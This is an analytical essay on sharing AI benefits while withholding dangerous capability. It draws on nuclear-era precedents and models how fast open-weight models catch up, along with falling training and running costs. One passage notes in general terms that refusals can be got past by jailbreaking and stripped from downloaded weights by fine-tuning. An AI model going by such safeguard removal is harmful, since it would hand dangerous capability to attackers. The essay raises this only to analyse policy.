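# The Time Limit on Withholding AI Capability, and What It Means for Benefit-Sharing Bargains

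## Sharing a technology's benefits while withholding its dangers

Separability is the possibility of sharing a technology's benefits without sharing its dangerous uses. It matters most to states that lead in a technology that is both useful and dangerous, because it gives them something to bargain with. A leading state can offer other states the benefits as an inducement to accept a restriction, while keeping the dangerous uses to itself. This works better for technologies whose benefits are easier to separate from their dangers.

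Nuclear energy is the usual precedent. From the 1950s the United States offered reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully, and since 1970 a treaty has extended a version of that exchange to nearly every state in the world. Some writers propose a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence (AI). *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), for example, proposes that the United States and its allies share AI's benefits with states that accept common safety rules. But an AI model, unlike a reactor, is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, and a rival developer who has never seen it may soon produce something as good. A leader in AI may therefore be able to withhold the dangerous part only for a while, and the evidence on how long is mixed.

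### The nuclear exchange

Within a year of Hiroshima, American officials were trying to separate safe nuclear work from dangerous work. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946 was written by a board of government consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The board classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the uranium, turning it into enough explosive material, or building the weapon. It proposed giving an international authority a monopoly on all such work. Nations and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, with some supervision, run power reactors on specially treated fuel. But only the dangerous plants could make fuel for the safe reactors, and the board estimated that each kilowatt generated in a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt generated in a dangerous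 one.

Washington and Moscow never agreed on the monopoly. The Soviet Union already had the bomb when President Eisenhower (1953) gave *Atoms for Peace*, his address to the United Nations General Assembly. Eisenhower told the delegates that the American monopoly had ended several years before and that the knowledge would eventually reach other nations, "possibly all others". He proposed that governments with nuclear stockpiles contribute uranium and other fissionable material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) to a kind of bank under an international agency. The agency would guard the material and allot it to agriculture, medicine and, above all, electricity for regions short of power. He saw it as an advantage that the plan could begin before countries agreed on a worldwide system of inspection.

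The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, but much of the nuclear sharing ran through agreements between pairs of governments. A Department of State record from the end of the decade notes some concern that these agreements undercut the new agency. *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* (2025), by the Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security, describes the early guardrails against misuse as weak in practice. Suppliers were giving out the benefits before securing much restraint in return.

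The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968, combined sharing with withholding. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Under Article III, they accept IAEA inspection of all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges every party to help with the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The states that already had nuclear weapons promised not to help others get them and, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

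More than 190 states now belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nine states, including those outside the treaty, have nuclear weapons, and only North Korea has acquired them in the past twenty-five years. Article IV deserves only part of the credit. The Task Force lists the exchange of technology for restraint alongside American security guarantees to allies and long cooperation between Washington and Moscow, and it adds that most states have never wanted the bomb. The record does show that an offer of peaceful technology can form part of a bargain that lasts for decades.

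The offer was possible because a country can run power reactors on imported fuel without having the plants needed to make bomb material. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to a few per cent, and bomb makers want around ninety. An enrichment plant, today usually a hall of fast-spinning centrifuges, can produce both. Reactors don't enrich uranium, but they do produce plutonium, the other bomb material. That plutonium stays inside intensely radioactive spent fuel until a reprocessing plant extracts it. A supplier could therefore sell the reactor and the fuel, withhold the technology for enrichment and reprocessing, and still deliver nearly everything that a country in need of electricity had asked for.

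Exporting states have turned this reasoning into rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, asks its members in its *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) to restrain exports of enrichment and reprocessing plants and to consider only recipients that comply fully with the NPT and meet several further conditions. A supplier that sells an enrichment plant should seek a binding promise that the buyer will never use it to enrich uranium beyond 20 per cent. For established enrichment methods, it should also withhold design and manufacturing know-how as far as it can, and supply the equipment on terms that prevent the buyer from copying it. Suppliers should also encourage recipients to buy fuel services on the world market, which removes much of the civilian reason for owning an enrichment plant.

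These are the suppliers' policies. Article IV makes no exception for enrichment. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for the US Congress, explain that American law normally requires a partner country to get American approval before it enriches or reprocesses American-supplied material, but does not require it to give up those activities altogether. The standard terms also let the United States demand its material and equipment back if the partner explodes a nuclear device or breaks off its inspection agreement with the IAEA. A government in that position might not comply, but the material and equipment would still be there to return, in a known place, and the supplier could stop sending fuel in the meantime.

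### Models, weights and two kinds of access

A large AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, together with a much shorter program that applies them. The weights determine how the model responds to an input, such as a question in French or a page of faulty code. Developers produce the weights through training, in which the program processes an enormous quantity of text and other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its output.

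Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months of work. Running the finished model takes much less computing power for each answer, because the weights no longer change, though a company with millions of users still needs large data centres. So a country that could never afford to train such a model may well be able to run one if somebody gives it the weights or lets it use a copy held elsewhere.

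In one of the two main ways to provide a model, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access as a service. Users send their requests to the company's data centre, where the company can inspect them and refuse some. It can also change the model overnight or close an account. The closed frontier consists of the most capable models whose developers keep the weights private, whether or not the public may use them.

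In the second, the developer publishes the weights of what is called an open-weight model, and anyone may download, run and modify them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer that term to "open-source" because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and some of the code. Without these, users cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but for most purposes they don't need to, because the weights already contain the result of the expensive training.

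Publishing a model's weights lets a recipient such as a ministry or a hospital run the model on its own computers, keep its data at home and adapt the model to a local language. No foreign company or government can then switch it off. But the developer also loses control of the model, because people can copy the file without limit and the developer has no way to find or delete the copies. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted models from the American company Meta although its licence prohibited such use.

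Model weights are harder to take back than nuclear fuel, because a state that "returns" them may have kept a copy, and nobody can easily prove otherwise. Reactors also use up their fuel, so the operator has to keep buying more, and every purchase renews the supplier's influence. A model does not wear out with use, so its owner has a reason to come back only when a better one exists. O'Keefe warns that a state could break any AI agreement and keep the weights and computing power it had received. Giving access through a service avoids this but leaves the recipient dependent on the supplier's goodwill.

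### Component, safeguard and time

Suppliers can try to separate benefit from danger in several ways, and it helps to keep them apart because they fail for different reasons.

Separation by component means sharing some pieces of equipment and keeping those that pose most of the danger, as when a supplier provides a nuclear reactor but keeps the enrichment plant. It works until the recipient can build the missing piece or buy it from someone else. General-purpose AI models are harder to divide in this way because the same weights support both harmless and harmful uses. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software so that engineers can repair it can also help someone break in. A developer can build narrower models for particular tasks, or try to leave certain knowledge out of the training data, but it then shares less of the breadth that made the model useful. O'Keefe identifies this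 breadth as the most glaring flaw in the comparison with nuclear materials, because AI has far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium.

A supplier can instead hand over the whole technology with a protection built in. This is separation by safeguard, using "safeguard" more broadly than nuclear diplomats do when they mean inspections. The consultants of 1946 had a version of this in denatured fuel, which is uranium or plutonium mixed with another isotope of the same element so that it would still run a reactor but would make a poor explosive or none at all. The public overestimated how much protection this gave. In April 1946 a group of Manhattan Project scientists issued a correction through the Department of State's release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They wrote that undoing the mixture would require separation plants of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge,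 and that building them and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take between one and three years. If a country might already have the plants, it would be unwise to count on even one year. They thought denaturing was useful as part of a system of control but inadequate on its own.

The AI counterpart to denatured fuel is a model that refuses dangerous requests. This can work tolerably well when people use the model through a company's service, because the company can add further checks around the model and repair weaknesses as it finds them. Users do still get past refusals with clever wording, which is known as jailbreaking. The protection is much weaker when people download the model's weights, because they can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means briefly training it further on new examples. Özcan and colleagues judge that the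 cost and effort are minimal, and they cite research in which users weakened a model's safety training by accident while adapting it for something else. A government would have needed an industrial plant and a year or more to reverse the denaturing of fuel.

Separation by time, in which the supplier shares last year's model and keeps this year's, is technically easier. The supplier doesn't have to split a general-purpose system into safe and unsafe parts or rely on the model's refusals to hold against a determined user, because it shares only a model it already considers weak enough to be safe in anyone's hands. The protection depends entirely on the recipient being unable to get the stronger capability elsewhere, so it is time-limited. Even if the supplier guards its own weights perfectly, the separation ends when another developer publishes a model as capable as the one withheld.

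The nuclear consultants of 1946 warned that the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed", and held that no agency could deserve confidence unless it was competent to keep redrawing it. They expected the technical situation to change rapidly, and anyone drawing such a line in AI has to expect the same. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that open-weight models were catching up with closed ones in only a few months. This broad claim needs checking against measurements of each capability. If it is even roughly right, a state that permanently gives something up in return for access to AI may find within a year that it could have had the same access without giving anything up. The open questions are how long withholding keeps a capability out of reach, and whether a lasting bargain can rest on that delay.

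## Separating safe from dangerous capability by time

A dangerous capability is separable by time while at least one closed model has it and no open-weight model does.

### What a leader can usefully offer

Three quantities determine how much the leader has to offer during that time. F is the capability of the best closed model, and O is the capability of the best open-weight model. D is the danger level, above which unrestricted access is too risky given the defences available at the time. This text simplifies by putting all three on one scale, though real capabilities can't be ranked so neatly.

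Suppose the leader offers another state a model of capability X. X has to be higher than O, because otherwise the recipient could download something as good for nothing. It has to be lower than D, because otherwise the leader would be giving away the danger along with the benefit. And it can't be higher than F, because nobody has built such a model yet. So an offer worth making satisfies

O < X < D, with X ≤ F.

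Until F reaches D, the leader has no safety reason to withhold anything and can offer any model up to the frontier. After that, D is the upper limit on what it can safely offer, while O, the lower limit, keeps rising. When O reaches D, no value of X fits between them, because every safe level of capability is already available for free. The leader may still be well ahead of everyone else, but any model better than the free ones would be dangerous to share.

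In this invented example, F rises by 15 points a year, O trails F by four months, and D is 160. F gains 1.25 points a month, so O is 5 points behind. The table counts months from the day F reaches D.

| Month | F | O | D | Offers worth making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 155 | 160 | between 155 and 160 |
| 2 | 162.5 | 157.5 | 160 | between 157.5 and 160 |
| 4 | 165 | 160 | 160 | none |
| 4, if better defences raise D by 5 | 165 | 160 | 165 | between 160 and 165 |
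| 8, with D still at 165 | 170 | 165 | 165 | none |

With D fixed, the range lasts exactly as long as the lag, however fast progress is. If F rose by 30 points a year and O still trailed by four months, the range would start out 10 points wide and still close in month 4. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, put the past lag of open-weight models at about eight months, which would make the range in this example last twice as long.

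Raising D by 5 points gains another four months, provided the better defences arrive in time. If they arrive in month 6, O is already at 162.5, so the range reopens at half its original width, after two months in which people had free access to a capability that society could not yet handle. If D rises steadily by 5 points a year, O gains on it by only 10 points a year, and the range lasts six months instead of four. D would have to rise by the full 15 points a year to keep the range open for good.

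*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what raising D involves. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails tailored to a company's employees. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise such emails, and let only a few people open sensitive files. These measures reduce the damage without making the criminal's model any less capable.

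This work can be slow even when the defenders have the better model. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that AI has become much better at finding software flaws than at making them easier to repair. Developers have to test each repair for conflicts with other software, and then the administrators of every affected system have to test it again before installing it. Defenders may therefore find many flaws during a few months of withholding but repair far fewer of them.

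### Who sets the danger level

Nobody can measure D directly. The closest thing in practice is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer promises stronger protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research group that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in every company policy it studied, for example for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers are often unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, so even the starting date of the separation is partly a matter of judgement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI applied its safeguards for "High capability" models to GPT-5-Thinking as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model belonged in that class.

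The threshold should also be lower for a model that anyone can download than for one behind a company's service, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. In the model above, D is this lower threshold. A leader can still offer capability above D through a guarded service, but it then relies on a safeguard as well as on time.

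Tse and colleagues add that the same model can fall on either side of the threshold depending on how resilient the receiving society is when the model is released. This complicates a bargain between states, because D is higher for a country with strong laboratory controls and well-maintained computer networks than for one without them. Models can be downloaded across borders, so the relevant D is arguably that of the least prepared country an attacker can reach. D also varies with the attacker. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes each actor as having a ladder with some rungs already in place, to which AI adds a few more. A model that is harmless in a beginner's hands may supply the last rung for someone with a laboratory and a virology degree.

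The leader and the recipient will therefore sometimes disagree about D. If the leader puts it at 160 and the recipient thinks 170 would be safe, the recipient will suspect that the leader is protecting its companies. The leader will find that suspicion hard to dispel because, as Ee and Kraprayoon note, outsiders can't easily check claims about a model they aren't allowed to use.

### Fixed levels and the moving frontier

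The derivation depends on F moving while D stays mostly fixed. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner draws the same distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the most advanced models at any given time, whatever they can do. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing has a frontier target, and it can concentrate on the few developers with enormous computing clusters. A fixed-capability target concerns one particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the American power grid or make smallpox in a garage. The cost of reaching that ability falls over time, so a government would have to watch more and more people.

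Toner illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in which advances in nuclear technology keep reducing the amount of uranium, and the degree of enrichment, needed for a small nuclear weapon. At first governments could cope by tracking large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. But soil naturally contains traces of uranium, so eventually anyone with a large enough plot of land would come under scrutiny. The controls would become more intrusive every year while preventing less. Toner notes that nuclear weapons technology has fortunately not developed this way, but argues that AI is doing so.

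The nuclear bargain also had a fixed-capability target, since it was meant to keep states from being able to make a bomb at all. It lasted partly because that capability stayed expensive. A state that wanted bomb material still needed a large industrial plant, decades after the first states had built theirs.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model this process for AI. They imagine three groups of developers, with large, medium and small budgets, and a "Capability X" that appears once a model performs well enough. As chips and training methods improve, each dollar buys more performance. The biggest spenders reach Capability X first, then the medium ones, and finally individuals, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same improvements also raise the performance the biggest spenders can reach, so they can stay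 ahead the whole time. This is the performance effect. It is enough for a leader that only wants to stay ahead, but no lead is large enough to keep Capability X exclusive, because the access effect eventually gives it to others.

In their basic model each group has to train its own models, so how fast a capability spreads depends on training costs. It can spread much faster if one well-funded developer publishes its weights, because everyone then gets the capability at once. O therefore depends on the least cautious developer near the frontier, and a careful majority does little to limit it. O can also rise without a new release. Toner notes that somebody might find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, so O should count what skilled users can get out of a model after modifying it.

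Some people argue that the frontier is what matters, because whoever has the best model can use it to defend against all the weaker ones. If so, D would rise with F, and the range would never close. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but treats it as one part of building better defences. Biology looks like a poor case for it. Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Software looks more promising, since a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it, though only as fast as testing allows.

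Toner's argument covers deliberate misuse but not the danger that people lose control of very advanced AI. She is much less confident that society could adapt to that danger.

### Available does not mean safe

After O has passed D, anyone can download the dangerous capability. Its spread does not make it safer, because D depends on how much harm people could do with it and how well society could withstand that harm, and wide availability alone changes neither. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the agencies no longer believe anyone can restrict powerful hacking capabilities to well-meaning users. If he is right, O has already passed D in that field,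 and the agencies responded with a call to action.

Developers who are deciding whether to publish a model can compare it with D or with O. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company did both before releasing these open-weight models in August 2025. For the comparison with D, the danger level, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model the way an attacker might and tested it on biological, chemical and cyber tasks. Its safety advisers concluded that the model still fell short of "High capability". For the comparison with O, OpenAI ran its biology tests on other open-weight models, and on most of the tests at least one of them already scored about as well. This second result is reassuring because the model was also below the danger level. A developer who relied on the comparison with O alone would approve a dangerous model whenever an equally dangerous one was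 already freely available.

The comparison with O measures what specialists call marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. An organisation that takes this approach could weaken a protection because a rival had released a similar model without it. Williams and colleagues doubt that the total risk would stay the same. The risk of misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Accidents are simpler, since a model that gives bad medical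 advice does more harm the more people use it.

Small increases in capability also add up. Suppose again that O is 155 and D is 160, and that developers publish only models at most 2 points better than the best free one. One developer releases a model at 157, then another releases one at 159, and a third releases one at 161. Each can truthfully claim to have added very little, but the last has crossed the danger level. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of this kind of accumulation and says developers should compare marginal risk with a stable threshold of tolerable risk. A baseline that includes every rival's latest release can't provide that threshold, because it rises with each release.

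By the same reasoning, a leader might hand over a dangerous model once O has passed D, because the recipient could download an equally capable one anyway. The leader would get little in return for something the recipient could have for free. If it also supplied computing power and trained staff, as a generous partner would, it would probably enable more people to use the model for harm.

### Several abilities, several kinds of user

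A model may be dangerous in only one respect, which a single score would hide. Each ability has its own F and O, and some abilities, such as translation, may have no danger level. An open-weight model can trail the best closed models across most abilities but nearly match them on a dangerous one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, on which OpenAI's larger open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. A general benchmark might have shown a longer lag. But near-equal scores can also mean that a test has become too easy to distinguish strong models, and the best models on this test scored within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

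Treating abilities separately changes the result of the derivation. Suppose open-weight models have passed the danger level in virology but remain well behind the closed frontier in translation and the diagnosis of common diseases. A leader could offer a model that is excellent at translation and diagnosis but poor at virology. The offer would be safe and better than anything free, even though the separation in virology had ended. This separation by component works only if a developer can keep one ability weak while improving the others.

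There is some evidence that developers can remove dangerous knowledge from a model without weakening its other abilities. Tse and colleagues report that when hazardous material is filtered out of the training data, restoring the knowledge later is far harder than in models treated after training, and performance on unrelated tasks doesn't suffer. But a user can still put the missing information in the prompt or let the model search for it, and researchers don't yet know which training material produces which ability. Bernardi and colleagues also point out that a model without knowledge of virology is less useful to students and to scientists fighting disease. In cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need the same skill, Ee and Kraprayoon suggest training models specifically for tasks that favour defenders, such as writing repairs. This would shift the balance towards defenders, though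 the overlap in skill would remain.

Cost complicates O in another way. Anyone can download the largest open-weight models, but few people own the machines to run them. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. They also warn that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, so that others don't have to do this difficult work themselves. Those users would still need to own or rent suitable hardware.

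O should therefore be the best free model that a particular person or state can run, and it may differ between the recipient of an offer and the attacker the leader fears. Suppose a hostile intelligence service can run an open-weight model at 162, while a poor country's health ministry can run only one at 150. With D at 160, the separation has already ended for the intelligence service. The ministry would still gain from a safe model at 158, provided the leader also supplied the computing power to run it. That computing power keeps its value in the offer only while such models remain expensive to run. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

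## The falling cost of reaching a fixed capability level

The first developer to reach a new level of capability pays for research, failed experiments and the training run that works. A developer who later trains another model to that level usually pays much less. Whoever uses either model pays for each answer it produces. These three costs change for different reasons and at different speeds, though people often treat them as one. The cost of being first has mostly been rising.

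Reproduction costs determine how many developers could afford to bring O up to D, the danger level, and running costs determine who can make much use of the model.

### What moves each cost

Pilz and colleagues split the cost of training into two conversions. Money buys computing operations, and operations produce performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the investment in dollars, f_h gives the number of operations it buys, and f_a gives the performance p that those operations produce. Better chips improve f_h. The price performance of chips used for machine learning doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and specialised features such as less precise number formats improved it by up to another factor of ten. Better training methods and data improve f_a because they let a model learn the same thing with fewer operations.

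The cost of reaching a fixed capability level can fall quickly. In 2017 it cost more than 1,000 dollars to train a program to classify the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 93 per cent accuracy. In 2021 it cost 5 dollars, which means the cost fell by a factor of roughly 3.8 a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least 4.6 million dollars in computing to train in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of roughly 3.2 a year.

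Training frontier models hasn't become cheaper, because leading developers spend the savings, and more, on reaching higher capability levels. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010. The first developer to reach a capability level also pays for more than the computing used in the final training run. Published figures can leave out the cost of earlier experiments, as the widely quoted figure from the Chinese company DeepSeek did.

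Better chips also lower running costs, as do smaller models, which need fewer calculations for each word they produce. A "mixture-of-experts" model saves calculations by using only some of its weights at a time. Companies that serve models can store text they have already processed and charge less for reusing it, and competition can force them to accept lower profits. But running costs recur with every use. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that developers can't spread them over many uses as they do the cost of training, though it predicts that the burden at any given capability level will shrink quickly.

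### How fast the training requirement falls

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean the yearly reduction in the computing needed to train a model to a fixed capability level. The name may be misleading because, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of the reduction might come from better data.

The standard historical estimate for language models is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which starts with a known formula that predicts a model's error from its number of weights and the quantity of its training data. The paper lets the effective values of both grow exponentially with the calendar year, so the formula treats a newer model as if it had more weights and more training data than it does. The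 growth that best fits the models' measured errors gives the rate of progress. The paper's data run from 2012 to 2023 and concern pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, so the estimate doesn't capture improvements in later stages, such as training a model to reason through a problem before answering.

A higher and much less certain figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then related each model's capability C to T, the number of operations used to train it:

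C = k ln(T) + b

The constant k measures how much extra computing raises capability, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability C with exp(Δb/k) times less computing. With k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, the reduction is about sixfold a year.

Estimating k requires models of different sizes that share a training recipe. Ho, Denain and colleagues had only three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The first Llama family implies a fivefold reduction a year, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. They could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs so much. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

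*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does not use k. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the team fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The lines cover 2023 to 2025 and include gains from every stage of training. The compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average that gives more weight to the scores the team trusted most.

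The individual lines range from twofold a year at one score to about 30,000-fold at another. In MIRI's full post, the steepest line begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score band with far less computing, by Epoch AI's estimate. Training methods had not improved that much in a week. A reader objected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, both widely thought to be inefficient, were driving the result. Without them, the average drops to 44-fold a year, while the median stays at 16-fold.

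Other problems are harder to remove. Developers may have tuned recent models to the benchmarks, and many recent models reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to running, where MIRI's method doesn't count it. Overall, MIRI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability level falls 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

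Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried nearly the same method in an appendix. Their results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, and they considered them less reliable than their main estimate. MIRI replied that an estimate of k from twelve models is hardly better supported. Both criticisms seem fair. Even so, the reader who called MIRI's method unreliable forecast a roughly 13-fold fall for one capability level over the following year, which is closer to MIRI's 20-fold than to the historical 3-fold.

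### Why it is cheaper to come second

The estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. A researcher studying the frontier wants to know how much better methods would improve the best models without more computing. A government that wants to withhold a capability needs the catch-up rate, which is how fast the computing needed to reach a capability level falls after somebody first reaches it. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, out of their main estimate to isolate the effect of computing in the final training run. MIRI included distilled models because followers will use whatever help they can get.

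Distillation is one reason catching up costs less. A follower can also use an existing model to write new training examples, which would be especially valuable if better data accounts for most of the progress, as Epoch AI suspects. The leader can make both harder by limiting who may use its model. MIRI mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. A leader can't limit use this way once it has released a model's weights.

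A follower also knows that the goal is achievable, which the pioneer didn't, and may know roughly how the pioneer did it. Investors who would have refused to fund the pioneer's gamble may fund a copy. Pioneers also sometimes overspend to be first. If extra computing yields less and less improvement near the frontier, a pioneer without a better method can still push ahead by using much more of it. The follower's saving then looks enormous, partly because the pioneer overspent.

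How fast the cost falls also depends on the capability level chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that older methods might have needed almost unlimited computing power to pass a very hard test. Better methods would then account for nearly all of the improvement on that test, but for much less of the improvement on an easy one. A dangerous capability is likely to be among the hardest to reach when it first appears, so its cost may fall unusually fast at first.

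For these reasons, 3 and 6 are probably too low as catch-up rates, though it is unclear by how much. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, so a policy that only works at one end of that range is risky.

### From 100 million dollars to 1 million

A dangerous capability might first appear in a model whose training run used $100 million of computing. If the amount of computing needed to reach that capability falls by a factor of r each year, the cost reaches $1 million after ln(100)/ln(r) years. The last column of the table also assumes that the price performance of chips doubles every two years.

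| Fall per year | Estimate | Cost after one year | Years to 1 million dollars | Years with cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 33 million dollars | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 6-fold | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 17 million dollars | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 6 million dollars | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 million dollars | 1.1 | 1.0 |

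Four years might be long enough to negotiate an agreement and bring it into force, but one year almost certainly isn't. MIRI's interval is wider still, from about ten months for a 200-fold fall to 6.6 years for a 2-fold fall.

The dollar figures cover only the computing for a successful run. A follower must also pay for skilled staff, data and failed runs, and these costs may not fall at the same rate. Progress also isn't guaranteed to continue at a constant pace from 100 million dollars down to 1 million.

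The leader's monopoly can end long before the cost falls to 1 million dollars. At that cost, a small company or a well-funded criminal group might train such a model itself. A larger rival with 20 million dollars could do so after about a year and a half at the 3-fold rate, or in less than five months at the 60-fold rate. If the rival then publishes the weights, the small company and the criminals no longer need to train their own model.

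### Token prices and task prices

Running a model costs money even if the model itself is free. Companies charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and the price per token has fallen sharply. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives 60 dollars per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 and 10 cents for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. The price fell 600-fold even though the newer model is far better.

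Prices show faster declines when compared at equal performance. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The rate of decline depends heavily on the performance level. MIRI quotes Epoch AI's rates for three levels as 9-fold, 40-fold and 900-fold a year.

Two models may need very different numbers of tokens to answer the same question, so Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the price of tokens by the number each model used to complete a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science questions and about 12-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. On a software engineering test, they had too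 few models to rule out the possibility that the cost had not fallen. Their rates are much lower than Epoch AI's highest, which they attribute to counting the tokens, including many more models, and starting later, after what may have been an unusually rapid early phase.

Gundlach and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of better methods from the effects of cheaper chips and fiercer competition. They looked only at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because anyone can host them, and divided out the fall in chip prices. That left an improvement of about 3-fold a year. This matches the historical estimate for training, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the two side by side, along with a guess of about 4-fold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. However, the match doesn't confirm either estimate, because the computing needed to train a model and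 the computing needed to run it could easily fall at different rates.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline. Zhu matched 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale and estimated how the price of a token changed at constant quality across the whole market, rather than for the cheapest model at one capability level. This quality-adjusted price fell by about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. All of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, while existing models hardly became cheaper. The quality-adjusted price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026, though Zhu warns against forecasting from such a short period.

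Zhu's market-wide approach accounts for part of the gap between Zhu's rate and the others, but perhaps not all of it. When Zhu tracked the cheapest model above each of two fixed capability levels, the price per token still fell by only about 37 and 57 per cent a year. The other studies cover earlier years, so the decline may have slowed. Zhu's index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Removing six whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the models' ranking but shrank the estimated price decline, in some versions by more than half.

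Zhu's data can't show whether the price of a finished task rose or fell, because the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. Zhu cites a report by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, which finds that the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen roughly 13-fold a year since 2023. Only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in that study appear in Zhu's task data, so Zhu's result isn't evidence against the study's finding. The better evidence still favours a rapid fall in the cost of a fixed result, but it is less certain whether the fall continued through 2026.

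### Why cheap tokens need not mean cheap work

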